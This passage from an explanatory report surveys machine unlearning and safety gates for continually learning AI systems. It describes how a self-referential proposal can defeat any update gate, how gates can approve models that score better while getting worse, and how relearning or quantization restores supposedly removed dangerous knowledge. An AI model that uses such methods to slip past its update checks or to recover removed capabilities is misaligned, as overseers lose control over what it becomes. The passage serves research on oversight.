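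A continual learner has a longer training history than any of these models, but its operator should at least know that history. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method can simultaneously be local, achieve retrain equivalence and work without knowing the order of training. An operator that logs every update could do without the last of these properties, but nobody has yet shown how to use such a log to correct a deep network exactly and with little compute.

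Yu and colleagues also say their claim does not cover methods that use the retained data, methods that prepare for removal during training, or certified procedures with more access to the model or the data.

The simplest use of retained data is to alternate gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on examples the model should keep. A small sample of general text may be enough to keep the model fluent, but Yu and colleagues warn that harder cases may need an amount that grows with the size of the retain set. The operator must also have kept the data, so the supplier can make its model forget Mrs Hale this way only if it has stored its other clients' conversations.

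### Training in separate pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues prepare for removal by splitting the training data into shards. They train a model on each shard independently and let the models vote on each answer. A person's data then affects only the model trained on their shard. To remove the data, the operator retrains only that model without it, and the result meets even the strict definition of unlearning.

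The amount of retraining avoided depends on how many requests arrive together. If there are 20 shards and ten people at random ask for their data to be removed, the chance that a given shard contains none of their data is (19/20)^10, or about 0.60. On average, then, about eight of the 20 shards (40 per cent) need retraining. For N examples, S shards and K requests, the average number of examples to retrain on is N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K. With 60 requests, about 95 per cent of the shards are affected, so this takes almost as much retraining as starting again with the whole dataset.

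Bourtoule and colleagues cite an estimate that deletion requests concern about one in a million items of data. The share of shards affected, however, depends on the number of requests, not the size of the dataset. At that rate, a dataset of 100 million items would receive 100 requests, which in a single batch would affect, on average, more than 99 per cent of 20 shards. Using more shards would lower that share, but each model would then learn from less data.

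That loss can be serious. The method made unlearning 4.6 times faster than full retraining on records of shoppers' purchases and 2.5 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.4 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points even when the models had five guesses per picture. The loss was much smaller when the team started from a model already trained on public images and split only the new data into shards. With ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points with one guess and by less than one point with five.

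A continual learner could use the same arrangement, with a frozen general model and a separate adapter for each group of clients. Mrs Hale's adapter is in effect a shard containing one person's data. Again, the drawback is that what the assistant learns from one client doesn't benefit the others.

### Why early lessons cost more to remove

Bourtoule and colleagues also divide each shard into slices. Training starts with one slice and adds another at each stage, and the operator saves a checkpoint before each addition. To delete an item, the operator returns to the checkpoint saved just before the item's slice was added and retrains from there. The later stages cover the most data and take the longest, so slicing makes the average deletion at most 1.5 times faster.

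A supplier that updates its model every month faces the same problem. To delete someone's data, it has to repeat one update if the data entered in the latest month, but all 24 if the data entered in the first of 24 months. When requests are equally likely to concern any month, the average is 12.5 updates after two years and 60.5 after ten, so the average deletion takes more work the longer the system has been learning. Handling requests in batches lets the supplier repeat the updates once for several requests, but it must start from the month of the oldest item in the batch. Among ten random requests after two years, the oldest falls on average in about the third month, so the supplier must repeat about 22 of the 24 updates.

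Mrs Hale has talked to the assistant every month for two years, so the supplier would have to repeat all 24 updates to remove what the model learned from her. It would also have to destroy the later checkpoints, because her conversations influenced all of them.

Even this might not recreate the model that would have existed without Mrs Hale. If the assistant learned discretion from her, that changed its later conversations with other clients, which are in the retained data. Retrain equivalence doesn't cover this kind of influence because it takes the retained data as given.

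### Certificates and differential privacy

Certified unlearning allows a small, known error in exchange for a lower cost. The usual definition compares two random outcomes: X, the model after unlearning, and Y, a model retrained without the data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) (Pr(Y ∈ S) − δ) ≤ Pr(X ∈ S) ≤ e^ε Pr(Y ∈ S) + δ

For example, if ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so unlearning can make an outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely than retraining would, apart from the small allowance δ. Someone who examines the model can therefore learn very little about whether it was ever trained on the data.

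A typical procedure first corrects the model to bring it close to the retrained one. Its designer proves a limit on the remaining error, and the procedure adds enough random noise to hide an error of that size. The correction may be a Newton step, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss. For linear regression, this step produces exactly the retrained model, so no noise is needed.

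Most of the proofs require the loss to be strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Ordinary training on the retained data then moves every model towards the same parameters, whatever its history. If each step multiplies the gap between two models by 0.9, a gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.005 after 50 steps. In the retrain equivalence theorem, by contrast, each step of gradient ascent widens the gap. The loss of a deep network is not bowl-shaped, so these proofs don't apply to it directly. One workaround is to train a deep network on data that nobody will ask to delete, freeze it, and train only a simple final layer on users' data.

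Differential privacy limits each person's influence before anybody asks to leave. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr(T(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε Pr(T(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Designers achieve this by limiting how far any one example can move the weights and adding noise during training. If one person later withdraws their record, the model is already almost indistinguishable from one that never saw it, so the operator doesn't have to do anything.

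Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept this as deletion, because each record still has some influence. Removing that influence entirely would require ε = 0, and the model could then learn nothing from anybody. The protection also weakens for groups of records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one email becomes ε = 20 for the 200 emails that Mrs Hale may have sent. Her emails could then change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee gives her practically no protection. The designer can treat all of a person's emails as one record, but this takes more noise, which makes the model less accurate for everyone even if nobody ever leaves.

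### Streams of deletion requests

A continual learner will receive deletion requests for as long as it runs, and errors that are harmless in one deletion may build up over many. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) sets out a framework for studying this in unlearning methods that use curvature. Each deletion can start from the published model, which already contains noise, or from a cleaner private copy. Starting from the private copy is more efficient, but it may still hold traces of people whose data was deleted, and these can leak into later versions.

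Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, explain why the usual standard becomes harder to meet over time. After 500 people have left, the model must look as if none of them had ever taken part. The distance between the actual model and one they never took part in grows with each request, so the operator must add more noise or do more computing.

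They instead require that, when somebody leaves, the new model resemble the one the operator would have had if that person had never joined and all earlier departures had happened as they did. Under this requirement, they prove that for strongly convex models, a fixed number of training steps per request keeps the loss of performance below a fixed limit, however many requests arrive. In tests on handwritten characters, where each request removed everything by one writer, the method needed fewer correction steps than earlier sequential methods and did better than differential privacy.

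The operator gets this result partly by offering a weaker guarantee, which covers each person who leaves but not all of them together. The requests also have to be independent of one another. If Mr Hale leaves because his wife did, the operator must certify the two departures jointly. The operator must also withdraw each old version of the model when it releases a new one, because someone who has both can compare them to reconstruct what was deleted. A developer that lets people download its weights cannot withdraw the old versions.

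Benarroch and colleagues consider only deletions, but a continual learner also takes in new data. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) models both: in each round the learner chooses a model, incurs a loss on new data, and may receive a request to forget an earlier round. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) gives a bound on regret, which is how much the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. The bound includes an extra term for the noise that certified deletion requires. A system can therefore keep learning and forgetting with a guarantee under strong convexity, and designers can calculate how much the forgetting adds to the regret bound.

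The most general result for deep networks comes from Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. Their guarantee covers any sequence of additions and deletions and works with any kind of model. They also found a weakness in sharding. The original guarantee assumes that people decide whether to have their data deleted without having seen the model, but they may ask for deletion because of what the model reveals about them. Their requests then depend on how the operator divided the data, and the remaining models can contain traces of that division that fresh training would not produce. Gupta, Jung and colleagues built a practical attack that exploits this weakness and carried it out on three image datasets.

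Their remedy uses differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training, such as whose data went into which shard, rather than the data itself. The operator must keep the individual shard models private and publish only their combined answers, with noise added. In the experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop the attack. The operator still has to retrain the affected shards after each deletion request.

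## Theorems about approving an endless series of updates

The operator of a continual learner has to decide whether to accept each new lesson, as well as remove old ones, and small risks add up when the decisions never stop. If each update independently carries a 0.1 per cent risk of harm, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one harmful update is about 63 per cent after 1,000 updates and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. A supplier that updates its model every hour would reach 5,000 updates in about seven months.

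The total risk stays limited only if the risk per update keeps falling. If the nth update carries a risk of 0.001/n², the risks add up to about 0.0016 over an infinite series, and the chance of never suffering any harm stays above 99.8 per cent. A slower fall may not be enough. Risks of 0.001/n add up to more than any limit, so harm becomes certain in the long run. However, that sum takes about 10^434 updates to reach 1, so no operator would ever notice the difference between the two rates of decline. A theorem about endless series therefore matters in practice only if it also bounds the risk over the first thousand or million updates.

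### A ceiling on gates that classify updates

An operator can lower the risk by making its update gate stricter, but a stricter gate also rejects more good updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk finite without eventually bringing progress to a halt. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and t_n the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants both

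Σ δ_n < ∞ and Σ t_n = ∞

The first condition limits the total risk. The second excludes gates that accept a few improvements and then reject practically everything.

The theorem applies to gates that classify. Such a gate computes some features of the proposed update and accepts it if the features fall in a certain region, A. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any region of features that safe updates sometimes reach is one that unsafe updates sometimes reach too. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of features for safe and unsafe updates, and let R be the ratio between them at each point. Then, for any α above 1,

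t = ∫_A R dP⁻ ≤ (∫ R^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × (∫_A dP⁻)^(1 − 1/α)

This is Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product. The product here is R multiplied by a function that equals 1 inside A and 0 outside it. The first factor on the right is a constant, C, which depends on how much the two distributions differ. The integral in the second factor is just δ, so with β = 1 − 1/α,

t_n ≤ C δ_n^β

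Suppose that δ_n falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1, which makes the total risk finite. If C stays finite for a large enough α, we can choose α so that pβ is also above 1. The t_n then sum to at most C c^β Σ n^(−pβ), which is also finite. The gate therefore accepts only a bounded number of improvements on average, however long the system runs.

Scrivens concedes that this argument has a gap. Some sequences of risks, such as 1/(n ln² n), fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, and with these the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. The result for a finite number of updates doesn't have this gap and is more useful to an operator.

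Imagine that the gate gives every proposal a score. Scores for unsafe proposals follow a bell curve centred on 0, scores for safe ones follow a bell curve centred on 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The operator expects a million proposals and lets the δ_n add up to 1. Its best plan is to spread this budget evenly, so the gate may accept one unsafe proposal in a million, which means accepting only scores above 4.75. A safe proposal has to score 3.75 standard deviations above its own average to get in, and about 87 in a million do. In general, the most that a classifier can accept is

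U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s)

where N is the number of proposals, B the risk budget, s the separation between the two curves, and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gate that accepted half of all safe updates would let through 500,000.

The budget in this example is lenient. The risks of a thousand updates at 0.1 per cent each also add up to 1, and together they give a 63 per cent chance of harm.

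### How far the ceiling depends on its assumptions

The number 87 changes greatly with the assumptions. The first figure in this table is Scrivens's, and the others come from putting different values into the same formula.

| Assumptions | Safe updates accepted, per million proposals |
|---|---|
| Separation 1, risk budget 1 | 87 |
| Risk budget 0.01 | about 2 |
| Separation 0.09 | fewer than 2 |
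| Separation 2 | about 2,950 |
| Only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe | about 18,300 |
| One in 1,000 is unsafe, and separation 2 | about 137,700 |

How common unsafe proposals are changes the result most. Since δ_n is the probability of accepting a proposal if it is unsafe, adding up the δ_n counts the harm as though every proposal were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, a million proposals include about 1,000 unsafe ones. If the gate accepts one in 1,000 of those, the expected number of harmful updates is about one. But an operator can rely on this only if it knows how common unsafe proposals are, and attackers can make them more common by feeding the system bad data.

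The separation matters nearly as much. In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots. The proposed updates were random changes to the weights of small controllers. Training changes weights in chosen directions, so safe and unsafe updates from training might be easier or harder to tell apart. Scrivens also tried 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 weights that steers a robot around obstacles. One classified every training example correctly, but its rates of accepting unsafe updates still added up to 52. A gate that Scrivens retrained during the run accepted nothing after step 42. Finite runs can't show whether an infinite sum converges, but these gates failed in both of the ways the theorem describes.

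Scrivens's main theorem also assumes that the distributions P⁺ and P⁻ never change. But a learning system will change what it proposes, and its operator may find better features for the gate to use. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only for a narrower range of risk schedules and only if the two distributions never become too different.

The number of accepted updates also doesn't show how much the system learns. Eighty-seven large updates could improve it more than half a million tiny ones. The supplier of Mrs Hale's accountants could bundle a month of learning into one proposal and spend a day testing it.

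Overlap is the most doubtful assumption. A given set of weights is either safe or unsafe by whatever definition the operator uses, so a gate that used all the weights and could work out their consequences would face no overlap. Overlap arises because a gate that is feasible to run uses only a summary. The theorem therefore limits gates that rely on such summaries, which probably includes many practical ones, but not automatic gates in general.

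Both papers are preprints by a single author. The central inequality is standard, as Scrivens says, and its proof is short enough for any mathematician to check. The conclusion that gates for self-improving systems should use proofs instead of classifiers is more open to dispute. A designer could also avoid the theorem's limit by fixing the number of updates in advance, fully testing each one, or allowing only kinds of updates that are easy to judge.

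### Certificates for nearby models

Scrivens's own solution is to accept only updates that come with a certificate. Suppose the operator has thoroughly tested a model with weights w₀ and knows that its behaviour stays a margin m away from anything unsafe. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance d changes this behaviour by at most L × d. Then every model within m/L of w₀ is safe. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes almost no time, and it never accepts an unsafe update.

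This gate also accepts or rejects each update by a single feature, its distance from w₀. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe model lies that close to w₀, so safe and unsafe updates don't overlap in this region.

Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, by training an adapter with 147,456 weights. A change counted as "safe" if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice the level measured after this training. The gate accepted 35.2 per cent of safe changes, and all 50 random changes that Scrivens tried within the certified distance were safe.

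The guarantee depends on L, which was only an estimate. Scrivens measured how fast perplexity changed in a sample of directions and multiplied the result by five for caution, but perplexity might change even faster in a direction that wasn't sampled. Without the estimate, the 50 safe results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The test was also easy to pass, since 92 of 100 changes outside the certified distance were safe too. When Scrivens calculated L from the structure of the model, the certified distance allowed only about 3.5 training steps on GPT-2 and about 2.3 on a model with seven billion weights.

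Updating a system past the edge of its certificate requires a new certificate, and the operator has to test the model fully each time. In the companion paper's experiments with the small robot controller, one certificate allowed an improvement of about 3 per cent. A chain of ten allowed about 10 per cent, but in the run that the paper reports in full, the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles, the margin shrank to 0.001 in a typical run. L was again an estimate, and in one of the five runs the gate accepted six unsafe updates, which a sound certificate would have made impossible.

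Another experiment on the arm had a better result, with the margin growing as the arm improved. But "safe" there meant scoring above a minimum on the task itself, so getting better at the task also made the arm safer. When a coding assistant learns to satisfy its users by refusing less, getting better at satisfying them makes it less safe.

Scrivens also trained an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps. The distance check approved 79 per cent of the steps and sent the rest to a full test of ten harmful prompts, where nothing failed. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 updates that went to the full test failed it, and so did the final model. A certificate extends a test's result to nearby models, so it is only as reliable as the test.

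### A separate range for each weight

Using one distance for the whole model is wasteful, because a model may tolerate large changes to some weights and almost none to others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give each weight its own range. Together the ranges form a box in weight space, and the team certify that every model in the box keeps a stated property, such as 90 per cent accuracy on an earlier task. Formally, a region T around the current weights is certified if

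E[φ(w, x, y)] ≤ τ for every w in T

where φ measures how badly the model with weights w does on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over such examples, and τ is the worst acceptable average.

To check a box, a program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input is 3 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 2.7 and 3.3. The program does this through to the last layer and counts an answer as correct only if it would be correct in the worst case. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

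The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose the next layer copies the value between 2.7 and 3.3 into two units, and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always zero, but the program tracks only the range of each copy, so it gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. These errors build up with depth, and in a deep network they can leave the early layers' weights so little room to change that those layers are practically frozen.

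An optimiser searches for a large box by widening the range allowed for each weight, with a penalty that grows while the worst-case result is unacceptable. Because the search may end slightly outside the limit, a separate calculation then certifies the finished box. The operator can then train on new data with any method, and whenever a step takes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest end. The guarantee for the earlier task holds for any new data, even if it is deliberately poisoned.

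A certificate based on a sample of examples must allow for chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. By this inequality, certifying 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence requires a worst-case score of about 93.9 per cent on 1,000 examples, none of which may have been used to choose the box.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that learned handwritten digits two at a time, and on a larger network for photographs, where only the network's final part kept learning. Their language experiments used frozen models that turn text into lists of numbers, with a single trainable layer on top to recognise hate speech or judge whether text was positive or negative. They obtained useful guarantees on the original task, often with little loss of accuracy on the new one. But they didn't update a whole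 language model, and they certified accuracy, which is much easier to define than willingness to refuse harmful requests.

The room for learning varied a great deal. In one of the digit experiments, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second task inside an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to at most 39 per cent when the team froze the few weights that mattered most to the first task, and to 73 per cent when they used an advance sample of the second task to shape the box. A medical company that plans to add a particular disease to its system might have such a sample, but a company that makes an accountant's assistant usually won't know in advance what clients will ask for.

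Each new task also adds its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, a region that can shrink but never grow. If the operator has kept examples from the old tasks, it can regain some room by calculating a new box around the current weights. The operator therefore has to give up some learning or keep old data, which clients may later ask it to delete.

### A proposal that defeats its gate

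Even a gate with unlimited resources that could examine every detail of a proposed update would face a logical limit. Moser and colleagues treat the current system and its proposed replacement as two programs, p and q. A gate, V, is a procedure that examines both and always finishes with an answer, "accept" or "reject". They want V to accept every improvement and nothing else.

In their simplest version, a program is good if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it is bad. Suppose that p is bad and that somebody proposes a program q that does the following:

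1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs V on p and q.
3. It outputs 0 if V accepts, and 1 if V rejects.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, so V has accepted a bad program. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so V has rejected an improvement. The same kind of argument proves that no program can solve the halting problem. It requires q to have access to its own code, which a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees is possible.

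For a fixed p, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, published in 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, as with "is better than p", no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Moser and colleagues go beyond Rice's theorem by considering a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, which seems easier. The list could be a program like q followed by endless copies of p. This q outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't, so the gate either picks a bad program or misses the only improvement on the list.

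The theorems also rule out several repairs. A gate that flips coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time is impossible, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer, and no ordinary program can always be right. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder for an attacker to write, but q is still a possible proposal. Moser and colleagues have published a version of their main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

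The theorem requires one gate to be right about every possible proposal, and designers can relax that requirement. A gate can avoid every bad update by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good one by accepting everything. A more useful gate accepts only updates that come with a formal proof of improvement, so it never accepts a bad one but misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a fixed procedure. Finally, the theorem requires that q be able to run the gate. An ordinary change to a chatbot's weights wouldn't give the chatbot that ability, but an agent that writes and runs its own code might have it.

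### Better scores from worse models

The trick also fails under time limits. Suppose "good" means producing the right output within T steps, and the gate tests a fixed number of proposals by running each for T steps. The gate can then always find an improvement if the proposals include one. A program that ran the whole gate inside itself would use up its T steps before answering, so it would count as bad.

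The gate's decisions are now correct for the score it measures, but the operator may care about a different score. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. Suppose a system has ten tasks, with a limit of one minute for each. The first version solves all ten but takes two minutes over each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails the last, so its measured score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 9. If each later version speeds up one more task and loses another, then after five updates the system solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Every approval was correct by the gate's measure, which rose from 0 to 5, while the true score fell from 10 to 5.

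Nobody in this example attacks the gate or knows how it works. Real updates might not follow such an unlucky path, and an operator might well wonder why a system that solves everything scores zero. But the same thing could happen less visibly at the accountants' firm. If the gate scores each day's replies, it could keep approving versions that answer faster but forget preparations that matter only at the end of the tax year.

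Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss in their example. They leave open how fast the scores can drift apart if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

A real release gate can combine proof with repeated testing. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes one with five acceptance rules, which its authors proved by checking every case within a limited scope. They reran their checks at each release and call the preservation of the checked properties "empirical, not a proof about all futures". Their evidence that the gate works in practice comes from a single run of particular models, and they graded the results themselves.

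### What a learner has to remember

Approving updates safely would be easier if learning new tasks never harmed performance on old ones, but a learner that never forgets needs a lot of memory. The hardness result by Knoblauch and colleagues treats each task as a set of acceptable weights. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a learner that never forgets needs "perfect memory", which roughly means storing enough about its past to determine which weights would still suit every earlier task.

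A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose the earlier tasks allow any value from 4 to 7, and the weight is now at 7. A new task allows values from 4 to 5 or from 8 to 9. The nearest value that works for the new task is 8, but that is outside the range the earlier tasks allow. The learner should move to 5, and it can only determine that if it has stored something about the earlier tasks besides its current weight.

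The result holds even if the designer settles for lower accuracy on the old tasks, because the definition already lets the designer choose how much accuracy counts as remembering. The designer has to restrict which tasks can come up, or accept that the model will fail to meet the chosen standard on some of them. Knoblauch and colleagues think the need for memory explains why replaying old examples tends to work better than penalising changes to important weights.

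Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, calculate how much memory a learner needs. Their learner meets k tasks one after another and must end with an error of at most ε on each. It can draw as many examples as it likes from a task, but once it moves on it can't go back. For some families of tasks, it needs memory proportional to

k × d × b / ε

where d measures how complex the family of possible rules is and b is the number of bits in one example. Learning a thousand tasks therefore takes about a thousand times as much memory as learning one, with no discount for quantity.

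The proof treats the learner's memory as a message. Alice sees the first k tasks and sends the memory to Bob. Bob updates it with one last task and sends the result to Charlie, who has to label a single example correctly. Alice doesn't know which task the example will come from, so her message must contain information about all of them. If it is too short, Bob's message must be enormous to compensate.

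A learner that can go through the series of tasks more than once needs far less memory. With c passes, the factor k/ε falls to about (k/ε)^(2/c), ignoring slowly growing factors. For 1,000 tasks (k) and an error (ε) of 1 per cent, k/ε is 100,000. Four passes reduce it to about 316, and ten passes to 10. Chen and colleagues take this as encouragement for replay. A deployed system can't go through its past experience again, but it can store old examples and retrain on them, though these also take up memory.

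Chen and colleagues think their one-pass result strongly suggests that continual learning is intractable. That seems too pessimistic. They prove only that some difficult families of tasks exist, and the tasks of a real assistant may have much more in common. Memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks may also be affordable. The small adapter described earlier has 262,000 numbers, which take up about half a megabyte at two bytes each, so a million such adapters would fill about 524 gigabytes. A real model would need adapters for many tables of weights, but a large company could afford even 200 times as much storage.

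An operator who cares mainly about safety can also choose what the model must never forget. The bound depends on the number of tasks the model has to retain, and the list of safety requirements might stay short while the assistant learns thousands of other tasks. The supplier could write its own examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, and train on them again with every update. Since these examples would contain nothing from Mrs Hale or any other client, the supplier could keep them indefinitely.

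## Experiments on removing knowledge from trained models

Researchers have tried many ways of removing knowledge from language models. They can easily make a model stop giving an answer, but removing the answer from its weights has proved much harder.

### Ways to make a language model forget

Most methods train the model to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

L_retain is the ordinary error on examples the model should still get right. L_forget is high as long as the model gets the examples in the forget set right, and λ sets the balance between the two.

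The methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent uses the ordinary error with its sign reversed, and NPO is the gentler version of it described earlier. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. When the input is about biological weapons, for example, RMU pushes the activations in a few layers towards a random direction, so the later layers receive noise. For other inputs, it keeps the activations as they were. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or to give wrong answers.

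The easiest way to measure success is to ask the model questions. Testers want low scores on the forget set and high scores, which they call utility, on everything else. They may also rephrase the questions or use prompts designed to get round a refusal. But these tests measure only the model's output, which can change while the knowledge stays. If the early layers of a network store the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, training could make a later layer cancel that signal. The model would stop giving the year, but anyone who disabled the later layer would get it back.

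Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that excludes such tricks. The WHO dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If the weights after unlearning would then be predictably different, they still contain information about the date. Complete removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

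where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, meaning how much somebody could learn about Y from the unlearned weights.

Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They take five groups of 157 facts, such as the years of historical events, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. They apply an unlearning method to all five groups, then retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. If it can then answer correctly, the unlearning must have left those facts in the model.

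### Knowledge that comes back

Deeb and Roger tried to remove knowledge using RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain loss, mainly on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. After retraining, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on facts from pre-training. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing gets about a quarter of them right. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for example, a model that recovered 88 per cent of that would score about 53, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

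They got a different result for facts the model had learned recently. They trained it on randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the other two methods kept recovery below 35 per cent. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2 per cent of them right, so very little seems to have survived those two methods.

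What the accountants' assistant learns about Mrs Hale may resemble the birthdays more than the founding of the WHO, since it arrives after pre-training and comes from few sources. This is encouraging for continual learning, but Deeb and Roger used only one such dataset, and two years of monthly updates might make facts about a client harder to remove than one short round of training would.

Forgotten knowledge can also return without any retraining. Companies often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of a few levels, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method was designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before compression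 and 83 per cent after compression to four bits per weight.

Four-bit compression can undo unlearning because it rounds away small changes to the weights. If the largest weight in a block is 1, four-bit compression rounds the block's weights to multiples of 1/8. Suppose unlearning has lowered a weight from 0.30 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.25, so the change is lost. Eight-bit compression rounds to multiples of 1/128, which is fine enough to keep the two values different.

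Developers make small changes when unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues got better results with larger steps in the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge, but the outcome depended heavily on the exact settings.

### Suppression and erasure in recent methods

These two studies are from 2024, and newer methods do better against brief retraining. Researchers also know more about why the older ones failed.

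Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never had certain knowledge is enough to remove that knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

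This result matters for the definition of retrain equivalence because a model could pass Yu and colleagues' comparison of predictions but fail a relearning test. A model that met Bourtoule and colleagues' stricter definition, which also covers the weights, would pass both tests.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation of what goes wrong inside the network. They argue that training takes a shortcut: it leaves the weights that produce the unwanted answer mostly intact and turns other weights, which did little before, into suppressors. Later training disturbs the suppressors, and the answer returns. To find each weight's role, they calculate

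A = w × ∂ log p / ∂w

where w is the weight and p is the probability of the unwanted answer. If A is positive, the weight helps to produce the answer.

Their method, FDCU, concentrates the unlearning on those weights. It multiplies the step for every other weight by 1/21, so training can hardly build new suppressors. A similar factor protects weights that matter for general knowledge. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. Lower scores mean more forgetting, and guessing would score about 25 per cent.

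| Method | Biology, before → after retraining | Cyberattacks, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6 → 52.4 | 35.4 → 59.6 |
| ELM | 32.2 → 41.2 | 27.2 → 38.5 |
| CIR | 32.4 → 33.4 | 27.9 → 27.1 |
| FDCU | 31.9 → 32.5 | 27.3 → 27.4 |

FDCU's results barely changed, but neither did those of CIR, a 2025 method that removes widely shared features from each update before applying it. FDCU also uses CIR's forget loss in this test, so CIR may explain much of FDCU's result. A separate test on harmful requests gives better evidence for the idea about suppressors. After retraining, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model refused 88.6 per cent of the requests with the full method and 81.2 per cent without the limit on suppressors.

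The retraining was also mild. Li and colleagues trained a small adapter on a fifth of the forget set, with one learning rate and three passes through the data. Deeb and Roger retrained on four-fifths of their facts and tried six learning rates. When they tested RepNoise, a defence designed to resist this kind of attack, a wider search of settings recovered as much accuracy as training the original model did. The FDCU results don't show how well FDCU would resist an equally thorough attack.

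Other work from 2026 doesn't suggest that the problem is solved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the mechanism behind relearning as still poorly understood. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, attributes NPO's weakness to the shape of the loss. Training leaves the model in a narrow minimum, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. The proposed remedy is to train the model to withstand the worst such change, so that it settles in a flatter region. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that relearning was much more effective than attacks that only change the prompt, on a benchmark of fictitious authors.

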